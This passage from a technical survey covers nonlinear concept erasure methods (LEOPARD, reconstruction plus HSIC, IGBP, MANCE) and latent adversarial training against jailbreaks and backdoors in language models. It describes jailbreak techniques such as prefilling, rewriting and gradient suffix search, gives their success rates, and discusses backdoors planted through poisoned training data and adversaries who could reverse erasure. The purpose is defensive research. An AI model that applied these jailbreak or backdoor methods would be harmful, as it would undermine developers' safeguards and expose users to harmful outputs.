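Independence is equivalent to the vectors having the same distribution in every group. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) train for this directly. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection, which deletes some directions and leaves the others unchanged. The defender chooses how many dimensions to keep, and training looks for the projection that makes the groups most alike.

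The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the average feature vectors $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ of two groups:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \|\mu_1 - \mu_0\|^2.$$

For two groups, HSIC is proportional to the squared MMD. If $p$ is the share of one group and the label kernel is the product of two labels, each coded as +1 or −1, then $\mathrm{HSIC} = 4p^2(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$. The population guarantee is therefore the same as Obliviator's. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions coincide, and a projection that keeps many dimensions may not be able to achieve this. In practice, LEOPARD minimizes an estimate computed from batches of examples, about 8,000 at a time for the biographies.

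The method depended on both of its parts. When the researchers minimized MMD alone and kept 250 of BERT's 768 dimensions, a neural network still identified gender with 88.2% accuracy. Removing the linear signal first, with an orthogonal version of LEACE, reduced that accuracy to 59.7%. In theory, an MMD of zero rules out linear signals too, so the difference comes entirely from how close training brought the MMD to zero.

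The table shows the results with LEACE as the first step. Chance accuracy for gender was 53.5%.

| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (original vectors) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 767 (LEACE only) | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Deleting one direction is enough to stop a linear adversary on such vectors, but after more than 500 deletions a neural network still predicted gender six points better than chance. The nonlinear traces of gender are therefore far more redundant than the linear signal, at least for a defender who can only delete directions. As with INLP, a defender with other tools might need to remove less information.

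On the tweets, this restriction was a clear disadvantage. With 15 dimensions left, attackers predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, and sentiment accuracy was 70.2%. FaRM, which can transform vectors nonlinearly, did better on both, with 53.7% for race and 73.9% for sentiment. The attackers in these tests were small standard networks trained for at most 20 passes through the data, so the measured leakage is probably lower than it would be under Obliviator's best-of-ten test.

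### Reconstruction plus independence

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham kept HSIC for removing the concept but changed how the defender preserves everything else (*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*). They object to Obliviator's use of HSIC for preservation because a high HSIC between old and new vectors doesn't necessarily mean that much information survived. As the shrinking clusters illustrate, HSIC can change a thousandfold while the information stays the same.

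Their method trains an encoder and a decoder together, without task labels. The encoder turns a vector $X$ into an erased vector $R$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $X$ from $R$ and the concept label $Z$. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a multiple of $\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(R, Z)$. Because the decoder is given $Z$, $R$ can leave out the label and carry only the rest of the information needed to rebuild $X$.

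The theorem assumes that each vector arises from the concept and some other content $U$, that $U$ is independent of the concept, and that different combinations always give different vectors. Write $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity, and $I$ for mutual information, the amount by which one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If $R$ is independent of $Z$, then

$$I(X; R) = I(X, Z; R) = I(Z; R) + I(X; R \mid Z) = 0 + H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid R, Z).$$

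The first equality holds because the encoder computes $R$ from $X$ alone. If the decoder rebuilds $X$ perfectly, no uncertainty about $X$ remains once $R$ and $Z$ are known, so the last term is zero and only $H(X \mid Z)$ is left, which equals $H(U)$. No vector computed from $X$ and independent of $Z$ can contain more information about $X$.

Simai and colleagues describe this as a sufficient condition for perfect nonlinear guardedness, but the theorem assumes independence, which is the part that stops adversaries. It proves that the defender loses nothing except the concept. When training is imperfect, if small errors in $X$ cause only limited errors in $U$, a low reconstruction error guarantees that $U$ remains approximately recoverable. There is no corresponding limit on leakage when independence is imperfect.

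The assumption that $U$ is independent of the concept also fails for real biographies, since profession and gender are related. In a simulation, the researchers made one of three hidden numbers increasingly dependent on the concept. That number gradually became harder to recover from the encoder's output, while the other two remained almost perfectly recoverable. Leakage stayed at chance throughout.

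On real vectors, the method kept much more information about professions than Obliviator did when attackers could predict gender about equally well against both. The figures are approximate, and the last column covers Obliviator with and without task labels.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, reconstruction | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
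| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Without any erasure, profession accuracy with BERT was about 80%. Much of the apparent accuracy loss from nonlinear guardedness with Obliviator therefore came from the method rather than from any necessary conflict between hiding gender and preserving profession information.

Different attackers still found different amounts of leakage. For race in the mention data, where chance was 50.1%, a neural network reached 52.9%, a Gaussian support vector machine 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbor classifier 57.3%. The nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, was the simplest attacker but found the most leakage, so a defender who tested only neural networks would have underestimated the leakage.

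An attacker who knows the defense may also be able to reverse it. Simai and colleagues tested this on toxicity in vectors from the language model Qwen2.5. They first applied an older method, which matches the mean and covariance of toxic vectors to those of harmless ones. New probes detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy in the altered vectors and 84.9% after the attacker reversed the change, close to the 86.8% for untouched vectors. Their own encoder compresses each vector to 512 numbers, so nobody can reverse it exactly. Probes still reached 77.1% on the vectors it converted, where chance is 50%. The topic of a text alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so a defender who wants to preserve topics cannot reduce probe accuracy much below that.

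The researchers also tested for independence without training a probe. They computed HSIC on new tweets, then recomputed it 500 times with the race labels shuffled. If the real value is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the vectors are probably not independent of race. They repeated this test on 20 separate samples of each size. If the vectors were independent of race, about one test in 20 would wrongly indicate dependence.

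| Tweets per sample | Alarms, mention data | Alarms, sentiment data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

For the original BERT vectors, all 20 tests detected dependence on race at every sample size. Erasure reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 67, but some dependence remained, and a defender who tested no more than 1,000 tweets would have missed it. The population guarantee therefore does not apply to the erased vectors, and an adversary with more labeled examples could still find the remaining dependence.

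## MANCE, repeated erasure under a limit on damage

Obliviator works without a trained opponent, but other defenders kept INLP's alternation of attack and defense and replaced its linear classifier with a neural network. In July 2026, Avitan and colleagues did this in MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure), which makes 60 small edits to each vector and trains a new probe every eight edits. They compared it with earlier erasers under fixed limits on control damage.

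### Moving vectors to a neural probe's boundary

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, introduced an earlier method of this kind, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP). In each round, the defender trains a new neural probe $f$, whose score is positive for one group and negative for the other. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest at the vector $x$. The defender then replaces $x$ with

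$$x - \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x).$$

For a linear probe, the formula gives INLP's projection. A probe made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, acts as a different linear function in each region of the space. The formula therefore moves a vector exactly onto the probe's boundary, where the score is zero, unless the vector enters another region on the way.

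In the four-cluster example, now with some scatter around each center, a small ReLU network can compute the score $|x_1 + x_2| - |x_1 - x_2|$, which is positive for the female clusters and negative for the male ones. With this probe, the formula sets whichever coordinate is closer to zero to exactly zero. Female points near (1, 1) move to near (1, 0) or (0, 1), and male points near (1, −1) move to near (1, 0) or (0, −1). Each of the new locations has equal numbers of female and male points. If the scatter is round and equally wide in every cluster, no probe can now tell the genders apart. LEACE would have left these points where they were, because both genders already had the same average.

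Erasure is less complete on real vectors. Iskander and colleagues tested IGBP on biographies encoded by BERT, using a new probe larger than the one used for erasure. The probe predicted gender with 99.3% accuracy before erasure, 95.8% after INLP and 69.7% after IGBP, which is still about 16 points above chance. Profession accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.7% with INLP and to 78.8% with IGBP. On tweets, extra rounds of IGBP narrowed the gap between groups quickly at first and then hardly at all, while sentiment accuracy kept falling slowly.

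### One edit, step by step

A probe's gradient can point in any direction, including ones in which natural vectors hardly vary. Avitan and colleagues suspected that moving vectors in such directions damages other concepts. They hypothesized that natural vectors lie near a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that edits along this surface do less damage.

MANCE starts with a neural probe that has 512 hidden units. For each vector $x$, the defender finds the nearest unedited vectors and calculates the directions in which those neighbors vary most. Let the columns of $B$ be these directions, let $\sigma$ list how much the neighbors vary along each, and let $g$ be the probe's gradient at $x$, scaled to length 1. The direction of the edit is

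$$d = B\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,B^{\top} g, \qquad \hat u = \frac{d}{\|d\|}.$$

Multiplying by $B^{\top}$ discards the part of the gradient outside the neighbors' main directions. Multiplying by $\sigma$ favors the directions in which they vary most. If $r$ is the average distance from $x$ to its neighbors, the edit is

$$x \leftarrow x - \lambda\,(\hat u \cdot x)\,\hat u, \qquad \lambda = \min\!\left(64,\; \frac{0.1\,r}{|\hat u \cdot x|}\right),$$

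so no vector moves further than a tenth of that distance.

Suppose the scaled gradient is (0.48, 0.6, 0.64), and the neighbors' main directions are the first two coordinates, along which they vary by 3 and 1. The defender drops the third coordinate, although it affects the probe most, and multiplies the others by 3 and 1 to get (1.44, 0.6, 0). Scaled to length 1, this is about (0.92, 0.38, 0). If the average distance to the neighbors is 2, the vector moves at most 0.2 along this line.

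In the text experiments, $\lambda$ averaged about 29. Any value above 1 reverses the vector's component along $\hat u$, so an edit is more like a push of limited length than a projection. Unlike INLP's projection, the edit doesn't guarantee that the current probe fails.

Each edit uses the unedited vectors nearest to the vector's current position, so the surface stays fixed as the vector moves. The defender trains a new probe before the first edit and after every eight edits, so the 60 edits form eight rounds.

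MANCE has two extended versions. MANCE+ applies LEACE before the edits, much as Saillenfest and Lemberger did in LEOPARD. MANCE++ also deletes the two directions in which the spreads of the two groups differ most.

The method is slower than competing methods. On one set of gender vectors, MANCE++ took about eight minutes, Obliviator 24 seconds and LEACE four seconds. Editing a new vector also requires looking up its natural neighbors, so the defender has to keep a collection of unedited vectors.

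### The comparison

Avitan and colleagues tested 119 settings. The 39 text settings combine three concepts with 13 language models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, using vectors from the middle layer. The concepts are gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), each with one control concept, such as profession for gender. The other 80 settings use photographs of celebrities and pair each of 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat, with two sets of control attributes.

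After each edit, a probe measures accuracy on the control concept or, for photographs, average accuracy on five control attributes. A damage limit of 1 point rules out every edited version whose control accuracy is more than 1 point below that of the original vectors. Among the rest, the paper reports the version with leakage closest to zero. If none remains, the method has no result for that setting, and the average omits it.

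The table shows average leakage for text, in points above chance. "13 of 39" means the method met the limit in 39 settings and came within half a point of chance in 13 of them.

| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | At chance | Leakage, 3-point limit | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 of 37 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
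| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 of 35 | 2.0 | 20 of 39 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 23 of 38 | 1.0 | 25 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

MANCE also helps as a second stage after other erasers. Under the 1-point limit, adding it to INLP reduced average leakage from 15.2 to 1.8 points, and adding it to IGBP reduced leakage from 11.5 to 1.6. (These starting figures come from a separate table and differ slightly from those above.)

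The omitted settings matter most under the strictest limit, 1 point, where MANCE++ has no result for six of the 39 settings, including gender in Mistral 7B. A defender could fall back on LEACE for those six, which leaves about 20 points of leakage for gender on average. If each counted as 20 points, the average for MANCE++ would rise from 1.6 to 4.4, about the same as Obliviator's. The average for MANCE+ would rise only to 1.9, so MANCE+ has the stronger result under this limit. Under the 3-point limit, the same adjustment gives MANCE++ an average of 1.0, well below Obliviator's 4.0.

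The paper reports conflicting results for Obliviator. The main results table, used above, shows it within the 1-point limit in all 39 settings. Another table shows it within the limit in only 13, with zero leakage, and the text says that it damages the controls too much in the rest. The detailed results support the first count, since they list 24.6 points of leakage for Obliviator on gender in Mistral 7B under the 1-point limit. The second table probably averages only the 13 settings in which Obliviator reached chance. On text, then, Obliviator's weakness was that it left some signal behind, not that it did too much damage. It may also have had too little data, since each eraser was trained on 7,200 examples here, while Akbari and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of biographies.

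### A small probe and a lucky stopping point

The probe that measures leakage is weaker than the one MANCE has already used in erasing the vectors. The measuring probe has 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps, while the probe inside MANCE has 512 hidden units and trains for 800 steps.

The paper's results show that this small probe missed a signal. After LEACE, it predicted gender from Gemma 3 12B with 53.9% accuracy, exactly the chance level. After the two further deletions used in MANCE++, it reached 60.6%. Deleting directions can't add information, so the gender signal must still have been there after LEACE. Many of the scores for MANCE++ also equal the chance level exactly, which happens when a probe gives every example the same label. This may mean there was nothing left to learn, or that training failed, as it had for some of the neural networks that Akbari and colleagues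 used as attackers.

A different attacker might target the directions that MANCE edits least, those in which neighboring vectors hardly vary. A faint signal could survive there, and the attacker could amplify it by rescaling the vectors. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that favoring the main directions even more strongly might protect such signals from erasure. They also describe leakage as a measurement with one type of probe, not a guarantee.

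The choice of stopping point also makes the scores look better. Avitan and colleagues fit each eraser to training data, measure leakage and damage to the controls on the test data after every edit, and use those same measurements to pick the best edit. They use the validation data only to decide when to stop training the probes.

With 2,400 test examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1 point. If the true leakage were 2 points after each of 60 edits within the limit, and the measurement errors were independent, there would be a 98% probability that at least one measurement came within half a point of chance. The errors are not independent, because every measurement uses the same examples, so the actual effect is smaller. Choosing the edit on the test data still favors every method that offers many versions over LEACE, which offers one. Choosing it on the validation data,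 as Iskander and colleagues did with IGBP in 2023, would have avoided the problem.

These problems can't plausibly explain the whole difference between 18.3 points for LEACE and less than 2 for MANCE+, since the same small probe measured both. But they mean the 0.0 result is not evidence of complete erasure. It isn't evidence of convergence either, because the paper reports only the best edit from each run.

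### Does the manifold constraint cause the improvement?

To test their hypothesis, Avitan and colleagues ran a version of MANCE++ that follows the probe's full gradient. It left 5.7 points of leakage under the 1-point limit, with results for only 20 of the 39 settings, and 9.8 points under the 3-point limit, with results for 30. They attribute the difference to the manifold constraint.

But this version also lacks the cap on the length of each edit. It uses the same $\lambda$ for every vector, 29.31, which is the average from MANCE++. Each vector moves $\lambda$ times its component along the chosen direction, so vectors with the same $\lambda$ can move different distances. If that component is 1% of the average distance to the neighbors, the vector moves 29% of that distance, almost three times the MANCE++ limit. The extra damage might come from longer steps, worse directions, or both. Testing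 a version that follows the full gradient but keeps the cap would separate the two effects.

The estimates of local dimension also don't fit the hypothesis neatly. Avitan and colleagues expect the constraint to help less as the number of dimensions in which the vectors vary locally approaches the number in the full space. They estimated this local number at 34–53 for the sycophancy data and 365–461 for the gender data. Yet MANCE++ had its greatest advantage on gender, while simpler methods had already removed sycophancy.

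### Entangled concepts

Llama 3.2 3B stores three concepts in quite different ways. The table gives the leakage after each stage of erasure, with damage limited to 1 point throughout.

| Concept | LEACE | LEACE and two more deletions | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Gender | 35.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 |
| Safety | 32.7 | 31.0 | 0.9 |

Gender, safety and sycophancy all leaked about equally after LEACE, but the sycophancy probe depended on at most two further directions. Gender and safety were more redundant, so a defender would have to delete more directions to remove them.

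But redundancy alone doesn't determine the damage. Across the 13 models, the two extra deletions left similar average leakage for gender (14.8 points) and safety (11.5). Under the 1-point limit, MANCE++ then brought safety to chance in 11 models. It did so for gender in only three according to the text, though the per-model results show at least four. Gender is harder to remove cleanly because it is closely related to its control, profession. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, gender leakage was 21.5 points under the 1-point limit, 0.8 under the 3-point limit and zero under the 5-point limit. Under the 5-point limit, MANCE++ brought gender to chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none.

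The photographs test entanglement more directly. Each attribute has two sets of controls, the five attributes least correlated with it and the five most correlated.

| Controls and limit | MANCE++ within limit | MANCE++ at chance | INLP at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least correlated, 1 point | 39 of 40 | 35 | 26 |
| Least correlated, 3 points | 40 of 40 | 39 | 26 |
| Most correlated, 1 point | 19 of 40 | 15 | 26 |
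| Most correlated, 3 points | 34 of 40 | 28 | 26 |

In the strictest test, INLP erased more attributes than MANCE++ because it stayed within the damage limit for all 40. Some attributes were easy to erase. LEACE on its own reached chance for 16, and for a rare attribute such as baldness, a probe may do no better than always predicting "no". Each setting also had only 300 test images.

The attribute "male" is the clearest hard case. Under the 3-point limit, MANCE++ removed it completely when the controls were unrelated attributes such as blurriness and pale skin, but left 37.3 points of leakage, the same as LEACE, when the controls were lipstick, heavy makeup, beards, attractiveness and stubble. Raising the limit to 5 points made no difference.

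No eraser could have done much better with those controls. The correlation between "male" and wearing lipstick is about 0.8 in this collection. Suppose half the people are men, and 90% of women and 10% of men wear lipstick, which gives the same correlation. If a vector contains no information about gender, a classifier that uses it must predict "lipstick" for the same share $q$ of women and men. It is then wrong for at least $0.9 - q$ of the women and at least $q - 0.1$ of the men. These add up to 0.8, so it is wrong at least 40% of the time overall. If probes could originally recognize lipstick with 90% accuracy, complete erasure would lower accuracy on that control by at least 30 points. This alone would lower the average of the five controls by at least 6 points.

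*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) derives a geometric limit on linear edits to entangled directions. If two directions of length 1 have an inner product of $\rho$, a linear map that preserves one and deletes the other must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This minimum is about 1.7 when $\rho$ is 0.8 and 7.1 when it is 0.99, and no such map exists when the directions coincide. For image generators, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) derives a trade-off between erasing a concept robustly and preserving other concepts, based on how much their activations overlap.

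Some entanglement between concepts comes from how the network represents them rather than from correlations in the world, and a defender can reduce that part. Akbari and colleagues found that, when given task labels, Obliviator preserved information about professions much better in DeepSeek's vectors than in BERT's for the same biographies. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* separates the task from the unwanted concept before erasure. This separation improved accuracy for the worst-served group with every eraser on all four datasets tested. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) has a similar goal for linear erasure, and criticizes earlier attempts for giving up linear guardedness to preserve more task information.

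## Latent adversarial training of language models

Refusal, unlike erasure, depends on a signal that an attacker can disrupt. Many language models refuse a harmful request when asked directly but comply with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusal. Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes refusals harder to get around by alternating attack and defense during training. An algorithm searches for a small change to the model's activations that would make it comply, and the training program then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the change.

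### The inner and outer problems

Split the model at some layer, so that $f_\theta$ turns a prompt $x_i$ into activations and $g_\theta$ turns the activations into probabilities for each possible answer. The contest, as Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) write it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \;\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

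where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_i$ for the desired answer and $L$ for the loss. The inner problem is to find the perturbation $\delta_i$, no longer than $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss. The outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low even so.

Projected gradient descent is the usual method for the inner problem. The algorithm calculates how the loss depends on each number in $\delta_i$, takes a small step, and shrinks $\delta_i$ back to length $\epsilon$ if it has grown longer than that. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical setup with 16 such steps, then four weight updates, and 500 training steps in all.

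Each search for a perturbation, followed by a model update, is a small round of the arms race. In gradient reversal, the adversary was a network that kept its weights from one step to the next and could fall behind the encoder. LAT searches for a new perturbation for each batch of prompts, so its attacker is never more than a few updates out of date. But the attacker can still be weak, because 16 small steps may miss the worst perturbation.

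Searching activations is also much easier than searching text, because activations can be changed by small amounts and words can't. The search can reach some activations that don't correspond to any real prompt. Casper and colleagues hoped that latent adversarial training would also help a model avoid failures that its developers had not found, such as those caused by new jailbreaks. They didn't expect real attackers to edit activations.

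The paper compared latent adversarial training (LAT) with perturbing the input (or, for text, the word vectors) and with random perturbations of activations. LAT usually gave the best combination of robustness and ordinary accuracy. Its advantage over input perturbations was mostly large on images, but only about 1% on text classification by the paper's combined measure.

### A target for the inner attacker

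The formula above describes untargeted LAT, in which the attacker succeeds whenever the model departs from the desired answer. The attacker can therefore succeed by making the model produce nonsense, which isn't a jailbreak.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a target. For each harmful request $x$ they collected a refusal $c$ and a harmful answer $r$. The inner attacker minimizes

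$$-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, \delta) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P_\theta(c \mid x, \delta)\big),$$

which raises the probability of the harmful answer and lowers that of the refusal. The training program then minimizes the same expression with $c$ and $r$ exchanged, while the perturbation stays in place.

### Layers, bound and benign data

Casper and colleagues perturbed one relatively early layer of their language models. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing several layers, each with its own bound on the perturbation, and settled on four evenly spaced layers. They perturbed only the prompt's activations because the attack and the training use different answers to the prompt.

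The bound $\epsilon$ limits how far the inner attacker can move the activations. Suppose the activations are a single number that measures how harmful a request looks. A harmful request scores 3, and a harmless question about a dangerous subject scores 1. If $\epsilon$ is 1, the attacker can lower the harmful request's score only to 2, and the model can learn to refuse everything above 1.5. Training then never exposes the model to a jailbreak that lowers the score to 1.2.

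If $\epsilon$ is 2.5, the attacker can lower the score to 0.5, which is enough to include the effect of that jailbreak. But the attacker can also apply a perturbation of −2, which gives the harmful request the same activations as the harmless question, so the rest of the network can't refuse one and answer the other. Unless training first moves the activations of the two requests further apart, the model will refuse both.

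Sheshadri and colleagues chose the bound by trying several values in each experiment. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) studied a more recent variant of LAT in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They found that larger bounds always lowered attack success, though most of the drop came by a bound of 1, and they used 6. When they perturbed one layer at a time, the middle layers (8 to 16) worked best, while the word vectors and the last layers worked much less well.

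A model could solve the outer problem by refusing everything, so the full objective also includes a term for benign data. For Llama-2, Sheshadri and colleagues alternated LAT with ordinary training on helpful answers. For Llama-3, they penalized any change from the original model's word probabilities on ordinary conversations, which generally preserved the model's abilities better. Neither version perturbs activations on benign prompts. The benign term keeps the model answering harmless questions only to the extent that the benign data resembles them, and ordinary conversations may include few harmless questions that look dangerous.

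### Jailbreak results from 2024

For their jailbreak tests, Sheshadri and colleagues started from refusal training, which teaches a model to prefer refusals to harmful answers. They added embedding-space training, which perturbs the word vectors entering the first layer, and then LAT. They used Meta's Llama-2-7B (2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024), which are now far behind the best models.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as judged by an automated grader. Prefilling supplies the opening of a compliant answer. In a rewriting attack, another language model repeatedly rewords the request. A suffix search uses gradients to choose text to append. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and higher scores are better.

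| Model and training | Prefilling | Rewriting | Suffix search | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 48.8 | 8.9 | 19.7 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 13.5 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 63.9 |
| With embedding-space training and untargeted LAT | 37.5 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 63.6 |
| With embedding-space training and targeted LAT | 6.8 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 27.7 | 17.7 | 16.8 | 46.4 |
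| Refusal training | 10.6 | 12.2 | 21.0 | 45.6 |
| With embedding-space training | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| With embedding-space training and targeted LAT | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 45.4 |

On Llama-3, refusal training made rewriting attacks more successful, but the full combination with targeted LAT brought the success rates of all three attacks below 7%. With untargeted LAT, however, prefilling attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time, nearly three times the rate after refusal training alone.

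Only the Llama-2 results show how much LAT itself contributed, because no Llama-3 version had embedding-space training without LAT. Embedding-space training accounts for most of the improvement in Llama-2. Adding LAT lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks from 4.3% to 2.9%, but the standard errors over three training runs were 2.1 and 1.3 points, so the difference could be chance. The drop for suffix-search attacks, from 1.9% to 0.7%, is a little clearer.

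LAT's measured benefit was larger under a second grader, which was more likely to label an attack successful. With this grader, LAT lowered the success rate of rewriting attacks from 17.7% to 5.0% and of suffix search from 8.0% to 1.8%, but that of prefilling only from 14.6% to 12.2%. The estimate of LAT's own contribution therefore depends heavily on the grader. Sheshadri and colleagues also checked some answers by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes recorded by the first grader were false positives.

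LAT took much less computation than training on attacks written as text. One such method needed over 700 times as many passes through the network, and LAT matched or outperformed it on all but one measure.

A later test found much larger side effects from LAT than early results had shown. In the early results, adding LAT to embedding-space training on Llama-2 slightly raised the model's MMLU score and lowered its conversation-quality score from 0.622 to 0.586. The model still complied with 96.2% of harmless requests. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Personality Alignment* that Llama-2 with LAT complied with only 13% of harmless requests, against 78% for the original model. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.4% to 7.7%. For Llama-3 with LAT, compliance fell only from 99% to 92%, but mathematics accuracy dropped from 75.4% to 45.8%.

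The two tests used different harmless requests, and even the original Llama-2 complied less often in the later test, so the compliance figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the loss in mathematics is a kind of control damage that MMLU scores largely didn't reflect. On Llama-3, both papers report the same MMLU score after LAT, 61.3%.

### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Someone can implant one by tampering with the training data. A backdoor is hard to remove with ordinary training if the developer doesn't know the trigger, because the bad behavior never appears during training. In principle, LAT can search for the activations that produce the behavior without needing the trigger.

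Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models that other researchers had given backdoors. They assumed the developer knows roughly what the bad behavior looks like but not what triggers it. Their baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which they used to train the models to prefer harmless text over harmful text. In the LAT version, the inner attacker perturbed four layers to make the model prefer the harmful text.

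A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer text. These are averages over the five backdoors:

| Training | Score without trigger | Score with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | −9.3 |
| DPO | 4.0 | −6.3 |
| DPO with LAT | 3.9 | 1.9 |

DPO alone barely weakened most of the backdoors and slightly strengthened one. With LAT added, the models scored nearly as high with the trigger as the untreated models did without it, and MMLU fell by less than one point compared with DPO alone. Sheshadri and colleagues say that LAT succeeded in every case, but the trigger apparently still had some effect. It lowered the average score by about two points after LAT, and for one of the five backdoors it lowered the score from 3.9 to 0.0. Also training on another team's approximate reconstructions of the triggers raised the average score with the real trigger to 2.6.

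LAT doesn't always help with backdoors. In some of the text-generation experiments by Casper and colleagues, untargeted LAT made a model more sensitive to its trigger. The lack of a target may be why, though the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways.

All five backdoors predated the defense. An adaptive adversary would implant a backdoor designed to survive LAT, and these experiments don't include any.

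### Weaker and broader inner attackers

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tried to make LAT cheaper. They studied language models that classify text, for instance by deciding whether a film review is positive. Instead of updating the whole model, they froze it and trained a small correction to the activations $h$ at one layer:

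$$h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The rows of $R$ are a few orthogonal directions. The correction replaces the part of $h$ along these directions with a learned value, $Wh + b$, and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. The defense is called low-rank because it can act in only a few directions. To save more computation, the inner search used a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in its feedforward layers removed.

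The table shows how often a suffix search changed the classifier's answer on film reviews. The search always attacked the complete defended model, not the reduced copy.

| Model | Undefended | Full LAT | Low-rank LAT | Computation saved per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 33% | 31% |

The parameter-efficient version trained at most 0.02% as many parameters as the full model contains and cut peak memory use by more than half, but it was clearly less robust. Random suffixes were especially effective against Qwen, succeeding 38% of the time, compared with 6% after full LAT. He et al. suggest that random suffixes cover a broader range of attacks than the gradient-based perturbations used in training.

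He and colleagues' tests on Pythia show how much the defense depends on its inner attacker. When the search for perturbations used the complete model, the suffix attack succeeded 26% of the time. Removing a quarter of the neurons from the copy used in the search raised this to 33%, and removing half raised it to 89%, close to the 97% with no defense. They normally kept the neurons with the most influence on the loss, but when they removed a random quarter instead, the attack succeeded 95% of the time. Perturbations found on a badly damaged copy have little effect on the real model, so training against them adds almost no protection.

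The defense also has to cover the tokens (words or word fragments) an attacker can disturb. When the correction applied only to the last token, the suffix attack succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 26% when it covered the last 20. The model's attention mechanism copies information from earlier tokens to the last one, so the attack can relocate, in the terms used for erasure, to undefended neighboring tokens and still affect the answer. He et al. prove that even correcting the last token perfectly doesn't in general stop this.

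In October 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues argued in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that the inner attacker in earlier versions of LAT was too narrow. Each search aimed at one fixed harmful answer, or at removing one direction linked to refusal, while real jailbreaks produce many kinds of harmful answer. Their attacker finds several perturbations at once, without a target answer. It adds each perturbation $v_k$ to the activations at an early layer and measures the resulting shift $c_k$ at a deeper layer, averaged over a set of harmful requests. It then chooses the perturbations that maximize the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix $C = [c_1, \dots, c_K]$.

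The nuclear norm rewards shifts that are large and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction give a nuclear norm of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, while two at right angles give 2. The outer step then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under every perturbation and to answer benign ones as the original model would.

Chen and colleagues report that this attacker draws a wider range of harmful answers from the model, and that training against it improves robustness to jailbreaks, which they tested with seven existing types of text attack. The wider search may well help against new attacks, but it still covers only additions of fixed length at one early layer.

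### Training on personality statements

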